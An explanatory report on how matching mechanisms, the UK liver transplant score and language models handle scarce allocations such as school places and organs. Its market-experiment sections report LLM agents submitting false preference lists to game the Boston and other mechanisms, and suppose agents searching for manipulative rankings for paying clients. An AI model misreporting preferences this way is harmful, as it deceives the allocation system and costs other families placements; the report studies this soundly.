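| Passive negotiation | At most 60% | At most 46% | No lists |
| Active negotiation | Typically below 70% | Typically below 70% | No lists |
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% | High when the stable result was also efficient | Mostly close to 100% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | Not guaranteed | Mostly 60–100% | Slightly lower |
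| Boston mechanism | Not guaranteed | Lower than the adjusted version | By far the lowest |
| Random serial dictatorship | Not guaranteed | At least 99% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Not guaranteed | Mostly 80–100%, but below 50% in some job markets | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini |

In three configurations, active negotiation produced stable results 99 or 100 percent of the time, about the same as deferred acceptance. But it did much worse with other preferences. Random pairing did worse than deferred acceptance in every configuration.

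Some of this gap comes from the rules of the negotiation. A job seeker paired with its third-choice company in the first round must decide whether to apply before knowing if a better company would accept it. If it applies and gets in, it can't switch later. Deferred acceptance avoids this problem by keeping every acceptance provisional. The experiment is therefore good evidence for delaying commitment, but weaker evidence that language models negotiate badly.

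*From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) simulated a Chinese marriage market without a central mechanism. Agents met only some of the possible partners and learned from experience who was likely to accept them. The paper reports a favourable balance between welfare and stability compared with classical and decentralised methods. It also argues that guaranteed stability matters less in a marriage market, so this result doesn't mean that a school district could do without a central algorithm.

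Agents can also fail to coordinate even when they know what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents with information about their partner judged its preferences fairly accurately, but asking them to plan trades brought no clear gain in efficiency. In one exchange, a buyer offered to change the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories and moved the allowance back to $5,000. Each offer was reasonable on its own, but together they did not produce a better deal.

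### Why honesty didn't simply follow strategy-proofness

In the two sets of preferences where some participants could gain by gaming the adjusted version, 95 percent of agents submitted honest lists under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 percent of people. Under the adjusted version, 87 percent of agents and about 70 percent of people did. Agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, as theory predicts because it is strategy-proof, while people had been more honest under the adjusted version.

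Top trading cycles was an exception to this pattern. Gemini agents were generally more honest under the adjusted version, even though only the original is strategy-proof. GPT agents showed the reverse. Strategy-proofness is a mathematical property of the mechanism, so it can't explain why the order depends on the model.

Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents either failed to follow complicated rules or looked too hard for a clever strategy, though the experiment can't show which. Agents were almost always honest under random serial dictatorship, which has much simpler rules. In Schmelzer's experiment with people, random serial dictatorship also outperformed top trading cycles. Agents, much like people, may therefore need simple rules as well as a guarantee that honesty is safe.

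If each of five agents independently has an 87 percent chance of being honest, all five are honest in only about half of the markets (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Many false lists don't affect the result, but some do. With two of the sets of preferences, deferred acceptance, the adjusted version and top trading cycles would all have produced efficient assignments if every agent had submitted an honest list. In practice, deferred acceptance did best because fewer agents misreported under it.

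Agents that misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism often got a better partner than they would have if everyone had been honest. Few did under the adjusted version, and many got a worse partner, even when the preferences made successful gaming possible.

Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets with language model agents may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than markets with people. The Boston results support this, but the results for the adjusted version are weaker evidence, since most agents were honest and those that lied often did worse as a result.

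The adjusted version was safe partly because it was hard to game, and that protection will probably weaken as agents improve. GPT-5.2 had its reasoning turned off, and both models are well behind today's best. There are only 120 ways to rank five schools, so an agent that could run code and knew everyone else's list could try all 120 and submit the one with the best result.

### Recognising the mechanism and reading the instructions

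The instructions didn't name the mechanisms or state whether honesty was the best strategy. Some agents mentioned both in their written reasoning anyway, so the models had apparently learned about these mechanisms in training. Hoshino and colleagues therefore recommend publishing explanations of how a mechanism works, so that future models can use them.

This should help when a district uses the textbook version of an algorithm. But San Francisco's old version of top trading cycles wasn't strategy-proof, so an agent that recognised the name and recommended honesty would sometimes have been wrong. Under deferred acceptance, ranking schools honestly can also be a mistake if the district limits the number of choices. Agents would need to know a district's exact rules, not just the name of its algorithm.

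The wording of the task also affected the results. The three settings were mathematically identical, but outcomes were efficient in 60.3 percent of job markets and about 67 percent of high school and nursery markets. Agents also ranked less honestly in the job setting. GPT caused much of this difference, perhaps because it associates job hunting with strategic behaviour, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

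The comparison between deferred acceptance and its adjusted version is harder to check because the paper's appendix prints the adjusted version's rules as the example instructions for both. This is probably a copying mistake, since agents given identical instructions should have been about equally honest under the two mechanisms, and they weren't. However, the exact wording used for deferred acceptance remains unclear.

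### Agents that trade for their users

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend in an office marketplace, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

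Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In two of the runs, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about a fifth of the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

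The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the results could differ in a market with more at stake.

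The choice of model also affected results in other experiments. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured how much of the available gain each side captured when two models agreed on a price. If a seller would accept as little as $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100, there is $40 to divide. At the study's average rates, OpenAI's o3 would get about $19 as a buyer and Gemini 2.5 Flash about $10. As a seller, o3 would get about $31 and DeepSeek-V3 about $20. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models in the Qwen family got better deals on both sides, and a model's ability mattered more when it was selling.

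Under a strategy-proof mechanism, a cheap agent that correctly copies a family's true preference list does as well as an expensive one. Families would therefore have much less reason to worry about who had the best agent than under the Boston mechanism or in open bargaining.

Even a cheap agent has to find out what the family wants. Anthropic's interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought a snowboard that its owner already had. The agent had presumably identified his taste, but it didn't know that he had no need for another snowboard. A parent might similarly ask an agent for a school with strong music teaching but forget to mention that their child can't travel there alone.

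### Chatbots and university applications in China

The best evidence of families using AI to prepare ranked lists comes from China, where students choose universities after receiving their results in the gaokao, the national entrance exam. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 exam. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm iiMedia that 78.4 percent of candidates have used AI to look up universities or draft an application plan. More than 60 percent of parents regard AI's recommendations as a key reference.

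Most large Chinese AI companies now offer free application services. The education ministry also has one, which recommends programmes based on a student's exam ranking and subjects. Families have dozens of choices to fill in, and fewer than 5 percent hire a professional adviser, according to a product manager at Alibaba.

It is less clear how many families submit lists that a chatbot wrote. iiMedia expected more than 92 million people to use AI application tools in 2026, about seven for every candidate, so that figure must include many who weren't applying. Its 78.4 percent figure also counts both students who only looked up universities and those who asked for a full plan. Parents interviewed by Zhang were cautious. One used AI to gather information but also listened to teachers and her child, while another said he wouldn't dare rely on it for something so important.

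AI can still help families that lack other advice. A ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou said in *How AI is changing the way China’s students select a university degree* (He Huifeng, 2026) that his family had previously known only about universities near home. Chatbots showed them which universities across the country his son's score could get him into.

Shared advice can also cause the crowding in the example with three programmes. In 南方+'s *让AI帮填高考志愿火了！专家提醒：容易掉坑* (2026), a Chinese news report on these services, Chen Hao of Xidian University warns that AI gives nearly identical answers to students with similar scores and needs, so applications concentrate on the same programmes and some students miss out on every choice. CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports a similar warning. Alibaba's product manager replied that students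 with identical scores get different advice if their preferences differ. Chen agreed that newer agents reduce the problem somewhat, but neither offered data on the choices students submitted.

Errors can spread in the same way. Wang Hui, an experienced admissions adviser, told 南方+ that AI tools often gave wrong admission scores and rankings, especially for individual programmes. If a popular tool understates the score a programme requires, many students could overestimate their chances at once. Paying for a human adviser doesn't necessarily avoid these errors. Chinese state television found firms charging 4,980 to 12,980 yuan for "experts" who were new recruits or part-time students and who took their plans from free AI models.

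American families use chatbots mainly to search for colleges, which make their own admissions decisions. In a survey of more than 2,500 parents by the consulting firm EAB, 34 percent said AI had helped them find colleges they hadn't known about (Education Week, 2026). Education Week also reports a survey in which a quarter of teenagers were having ongoing chats with AI tools about their college search.

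There is much less evidence about younger children's schools. The Walton Family Foundation supported a pilot chatbot that let parents in one Pennsylvania district compare schools' test scores, attendance and teacher quality. No survey appears to have measured how many parents use chatbots to rank schools for a district's assignment algorithm.

### How far the experiments apply to real systems

Hoshino and colleagues gave each agent a complete list labelled as its true preferences, so being honest meant copying the list. A real agent would first have to build that list by talking to a family, whose preferences may be vague or may change as the family learns what is available. The 95 percent honesty rate measures only how often agents passed on the list they were given. A family could still get a poor result if its agent misunderstood its preferences and honestly reported the wrong list.

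The instructions also didn't push agents to win at others' expense. In the negotiations, each agent's goal was to get a partner as high on its list as possible, but the instructions suggested compromising with partners lower down. A company that advertised its success at getting children into popular schools might tell its agent to look for false rankings that would get a child a better placement. Aggressive instructions made little difference in Anthropic's market, but agents there were bargaining over goods such as a used bike, which is a poor test of whether an agent would misreport a school ranking.

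Real school systems also have far more than ten agents, and each school has many seats. Full information is unrealistic for a family acting alone, which can't see thousands of other applicants' lists. A company that advises a large share of applicants could know much more, because it would see many of their plans before the deadline. It could then spread students across programmes, or help its paying customers avoid the crowded ones. There is no evidence that any company does the latter, but a district that relies on families not knowing each other's lists should consider that an advising company might know many of them.

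The results apply least to kidney exchange. A hospital's main strategic choice is which pairs to submit, and none of these experiments let agents withhold anything from a shared pool. An agent that always ranked honestly could still tell its hospital to keep two easy-to-match pairs and match them with each other. Researchers could test this by giving hospital agents realistic pools of pairs and comparing what they submit to an exchange that simply maximises transplants with what they submit to one that awards points for each pair based on the number of transplants it adds.

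## AI models that make or inform allocation decisions

The agents in the market experiments worked for participants, but a model can also rank participants or advise the official who does. The UK has used a predictive model to rank liver patients since March 2018, and researchers have recently tested how language models choose between patients who need a kidney.

### How the UK's liver score works

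Before 2018, livers in the UK went to transplant centres by region, and doctors there chose patients by need, using a formula based on a few blood markers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, a working group began looking in 2013 for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group recommended ranking patients by how much longer each would live with the donated liver than without it.

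Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the Transplant Benefit Score combines two statistical models, one predicting survival on the waiting list and the other predicting survival after a transplant. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* It is much simpler than a language model, but its weights come from past data, unlike the points in the American kidney pilot, which a committee chose.

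Let T₁ be the number of years a patient would live with the liver on offer, T₀ the number without a transplant, and E the average that the models predict. The score is in effect:

score = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)]

The "min" means that years after the fifth don't count. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that data for five years "were readily available" and data for longer periods were not.

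Suppose a liver would suit both Nadia, who is 30, and Owen, who is 65. The table gives invented predictions in years.

| Prediction | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without one | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| **Score** | **2.0** | **3.5** |
| Whole lifetime, with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Whole lifetime, without one | 4 | 1 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **26** | **11** |

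Owen gets the liver, although Nadia would gain more than twice as many years over her lifetime.

About 85 percent of recipients survive five years, so the first half of the formula is roughly 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Younger patients tend to survive longer on the waiting list, which lowers their scores. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic because predicting survival after a transplant was supposed to be the new system's main advantage.

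Choosing Owen is defensible because Nadia can probably wait and he can't. Giving him this liver and her a later one could save both, but only if Nadia's turn comes. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 couldn't score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Younger patients often have different diseases, so the score may not explain the whole difference.

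The score also does not measure how waiting affects people who survive it. One patient, who got a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, described being too ill to work by the second year and wrote, "I wasn’t living; I was existing."

A patient group had warned officials about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers chose the right goal but measured it over too short a period. This flaw was present from the start, so it isn't strictly objective drift. Nor was the goal unstated, because NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more life-years among the scheme's expected benefits.

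The score also predicted that, of two otherwise identical patients, the one with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list, which lowered that patient's priority. For most of the score's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through it. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer from different sets of records, and the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look sensible on its own, so the error became obvious only when researchers ran the same simulated patients through both.

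### Revisions and the 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's weights in October 2022 to correct the cancer problem. In May 2023 it also set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

The scheme's effect on deaths is hard to judge from the yearly figures. Before it began, 10 to 11 percent of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, and the pandemic disrupted some of those years. Narayanan and colleagues cite follow-up studies that found the scheme saves more lives than the old one. They suspect this is because the scheme measures need better or because livers now go to patients across the country.

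Some parts of the system make up for what the score leaves out. A random draw sends about a tenth of the livers in the scheme's main stage to a separate queue for patients with less typical conditions, such as unbearable itching. Centres still choose the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. In its statement *NLOS*, PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, calls this discretion a lifeline for some of them.

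In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked officials to count more of the years that younger patients could gain, consider quality of life and explain the calculation clearly. That September, a draft of the official review recommended a simpler score based on need that would include quality of life and would not use age without adjustment. It also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) described work on the likely impact of the recommendations as still under way. A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that implementation would follow.

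### How language models choose between kidney patients

The liver score's developers had to choose a target and a time limit. A person can ask a language model which patient should get an organ without specifying either, and the model's answer then depends on priorities it learned in training.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models' choices with those people made in earlier studies. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind today's best. In the main experiment, each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. Each question described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and in nine questions the patients differed in only one of these. A second experiment reused the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, which vary in age, drinking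 and general health.

| What differed | What most people chose | What the models chose |
|---|---|---|
| Age only | The younger patient | The same |
| Drinking only | The lighter drinker | The same |
| Dependents only | The patient with more dependents | GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed; Claude 3.5 Haiku chose fewer dependents; Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent |
| A younger heavy drinker or an older light drinker | Usually the younger patient | Many chose the lighter drinker; the DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient |

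The models' choices therefore matched people's on most single facts, but the models often weighed those facts differently. People usually put age before drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. The two DeepSeek models never chose the older patient in that case. In a third set of questions, designed to divide opinion, models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours they would work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity.

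The models' answers also showed much less disagreement than people's. In the first experiment, about 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of each model's. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it regularly and the models almost never did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

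Part of this gap comes from comparing one model with many people. Individuals may each hold firm views but disagree with one another, and a points table never chooses at random either. Patients may also prefer an allocator that treats identical cases identically. It is more worrying that the models gave firm answers to questions that divide people, because a doctor who consulted one might not realise that the choice was controversial.

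Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models, which means they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. They used 30 decisions from each of 132 people, or 3,960 in all, and tested the models on another ten decisions per person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58 percent of the decisions to 77 percent. With coin flips allowed, it improved from 45 to 66 percent. Fine-tuning also brought the models' treatment of drinking and dependents closer to people's.

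Fine-tuning didn't teach the models when to flip a coin instead of making a firm choice. None of them had chosen the coin flip before fine-tuning. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60 percent of those choices were in cases where the person had made a firm choice. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

A simple decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted 78 percent of the decisions without coin flips and 64 percent with them. When the facts already fit in a table, a hospital would gain little accuracy by using a language model instead of a decision tree, and hospital staff could read the tree's rules.

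### Judging patients responsible without penalising them

In August 2026, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models on cases where a patient's own behaviour may have contributed to an illness. Seven ran both with and without extended reasoning, which gave 19 versions in total. Two patients needed the same kidney. Patient A had no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B had, for example, smoked or drunk heavily.

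People and models rated Patient B almost equally responsible for the behaviour, with averages of 4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. But 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to Patient A, while reasoning models did so in 9.4 percent of their answers and other models in 24.7 percent. Most versions nearly always left the decision to chance.

The models seem to have discounted responsibility deliberately. In their written reasoning, models that rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose a random draw usually acknowledged the responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. They also rated deciding by behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. Turning on extended reasoning made most models hold Patient B more responsible, but if anything it made them more likely to randomise.

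This doesn't make the models wrong. Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that behaviour should affect who gets care, and many people would want a hospital to ignore it. The problem is that a doctor whose view of responsibility matches a model's answers might expect it to recommend Patient A. A hospital that used the model would be adopting a view on blame that it had never discussed.

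The results also seem to contradict the earlier study, where models almost never flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording of the random option didn't explain the difference. They attribute it to the cases, because their two patients differed only in the behaviour, and they had told the models to treat its medical effects as equal. The models were also newer, which may have mattered. Either way, an official couldn't have used the first study to predict what the models would do in the second.

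### What changes when a model does the allocating

The table compares three kinds of allocator. The conversational one is hypothetical.

| | Fixed matching rule | Predictive score | Conversational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Deferred acceptance | UK liver score | A chatbot that reads requests for housing |
| What participants can change | Their ranked list | Recorded facts, such as a treatment | Anything they write |
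| Source of the objective | A written rule | A chosen target and past data | Training and instructions |
| How it changes | Officials rewrite the rule | Statisticians re-estimate the weights | A new version, further training or new instructions |

Free text gives participants far more to manipulate than a ranking does. A proof of strategy-proofness covers every possible ranking of schools, but nobody can list every letter a family might write. A family has one true ranking but could write many honest letters, and some would probably work better than others. People who write well, or have a good AI agent write for them, could gain an advantage without lying.

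Neither study let patients write their own requests, so this is an inference, but Hosseini and colleagues' results support it. In some of their cases, Patient B hadn't known about the health risks and had no easy way to find out. This detail cut the share of answers that gave Patient A the kidney from 37.4 to 12.6 percent among models without extended reasoning. If a coin flip decided every other case, Patient B's chance of getting the kidney would rise from about 31 to 44 percent. People's decisions changed much less. A real patient could claim not to have known, and a hospital would struggle to disprove it. A well-designed system might treat such a claim more sceptically than a fact in a test question.

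A model that learns from past decisions can also learn from past gaming. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that models trained on transplant records may fail if they ignore how hospitals respond to the rules. The balloon pumps that moved heart patients up the list show how this could happen. Suppose 100 patients a year got a pump before it brought priority, and 40 of them would have died within a month without a new heart. Once the pump brings priority, doctors give it to another 100 patients, of whom only 10 would have died under the same conditions.

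A model trained on the old records gives everyone with a pump a 40 percent risk, which is far too high for the new group. If statisticians retrain it on the new records and no other data distinguish the groups, it gives everyone with a pump a risk of 50/200, or 25 percent. That is too low for the patients who needed the pump all along. Doctors may then respond to the new weights, which would require retraining the model again. Anagnostides and colleagues note that repeated retraining converges under certain assumptions, but the resulting model can still give the sickest patients too little priority.

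A model that learns to imitate decisions instead of predicting survival poses a different danger because it can copy the biases in those decisions. When American procurement organisations skipped the kidney list, the recipients had typically spent less time on dialysis and were more likely to have private insurance. A model trained on those placements could learn to favour patients with these characteristics. This too is an inference, but committees have shown such preferences before. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes the Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients in the 1960s and relied heavily on their economic status, a bias that a model trained on its choices would have learned.

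Retraining can also change an allocator's priorities without a vote. Dickerson and colleagues used fewer than 4,000 examples to change how models treated drinkers and parents. They did this on purpose, but a company that retrained a model to make it more polite or better at medicine could shift the same priorities by accident. Nobody has shown this happening in a working allocation system. Still, extended reasoning made a difference in the August 2026 study, which at least suggests that officials should retest a model after changing its settings.

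Fixed rules can also change by accident. In September 2019, an untested change to the UK liver scheme went live alongside updates for kidneys and pancreases, and altered how many patients appeared in the ranking. Officials removed it after eight days. They could identify it because they knew what the ranking was supposed to look like. The same check is possible for a language model only if someone has recorded its earlier choices on the same cases.

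Slow change has drawbacks too. In the American kidney pilot, points that the board had already approved took almost four years to take effect, and PSC Support complains that some agreed changes to the liver scheme hadn't taken effect after more than five years. A model that officials could update in a week would help patients affected by such delays, as long as somebody with authority approved the update.

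### Local justice and the proposed remedies

Das argues that designers should start with "local justice", a term from the political philosopher Jon Elster for the principles that institutions have developed for sharing out particular goods. An emergency ward, a selective school and a homeless shelter all allocate something scarce, but people accept different reasons for a decision in each. Das focuses on three principles that depend on how well off a person would be before and after getting the resource:

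- Help the person in greatest need. Owen gets the liver, because he would die sooner without it.
- Choose the person who will be best off afterwards. Nadia gets it, since she would live longer with a transplant.
- Choose the person who gains most. Nadia gets it if whole lifetimes count, and Owen gets it if only five years do.

The UK's score officially follows the last principle but mostly works like the first. Neither principle is right in every setting. Das observes that putting the sickest patients first can produce worse results overall, yet people may accept this because they don't want to live in a society that abandons anyone. Choices that seem fair within each institution can also be unfair in combination, for instance if the same group comes last for housing, schools and organs.

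General-purpose models make it harder to confine each of these principles to the setting it suits. A points table contains only what its committee put there, but a language model's training can affect how it handles every task. In the August 2026 study, most models preferred a random draw whether the patients needed a kidney, lung cancer treatment or a new hip, though a draw may suit one of these settings and not another. The exceptions are also worrying. Without extended reasoning, one version of Claude Haiku chose Patient A in 85 percent of hip cases and none of the kidney or lung cases. Officials could instruct a model to follow a particular principle, but they would have to test whether it did.

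Das also separates four questions: what counts as a good outcome, how to predict it, how to find the best allocation, and what incentives the system creates. In the liver scheme, critics could accept the predictions and still object to the five-year target. If a conversational model only names a patient, it answers the first three questions at once, and a critic can't tell whether it misjudged the patient's chances or gave them a different weight than the critic would.

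Narayanan and colleagues similarly recommend examining what a model predicts as well as the facts it uses. Removing age from the liver score would not necessarily make it fair, because other facts can stand in for age. They prefer better data, or a constraint that keeps recipients' ages close to what society considers fair. Both remedies work only if someone can state the target. Testers have to infer a language model's target from its choices, and they can easily miss a problem if they vary one fact at a time. Most models in Dickerson and colleagues' study passed separate tests on age and drinking but changed the order of priorities when both varied together.

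Another proposal is to let the people affected shape the objective. Das describes a system in which each stakeholder builds a model of their own views and the models then vote, which keeps disagreements visible. Fine-tuning one language model on everyone's choices could hide those disagreements, since the fine-tuned models chose to flip a coin in the wrong cases. Participants would also find it hard to check whether their views had made any difference to the single model.

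Random audits and features that are hard to manipulate help only when an auditor can establish the truth. An auditor can check whether a patient has a balloon pump, but not how bad the itching was last month. This creates a conflict for the liver scheme, because patients want it to consider quality of life. PSC Support agrees with the review that validated tools for measuring quality of life are lacking. A standard questionnaire would at least limit what patients could exaggerate. A free-text account would let them describe suffering that no questionnaire covers, but it would also reward persuasive writers.

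Transparency has a similar drawback. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old whose case the *Financial Times* investigated, discovered by accident that the liver score would decide her place. Doctors couldn't override it, and she had no right of appeal. She learned how the score treated younger patients from an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, which applied the same formula to everyone and let her change one fact at a time. A language model's answer might depend on the wording as well as the facts, and it could change with the next version. A public calculator would also show people which claims raise their score. That would do no harm under a strategy-proof rule, but a learned score isn't guaranteed to be strategy-proof.

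An agency could keep more of these protections by using a language model only to collect information and ranking applicants by a published rule. A housing office, for example, could use a chatbot to turn a family's account into answers on a standard form, then let the family correct the form before a points table ranked it. The office could still vote on the points and check the answers. However, the model would determine which parts of the account counted as "unsafe housing", for example, so the office would need to test whether it filled in the form the same way for families who described the same situation in different words.
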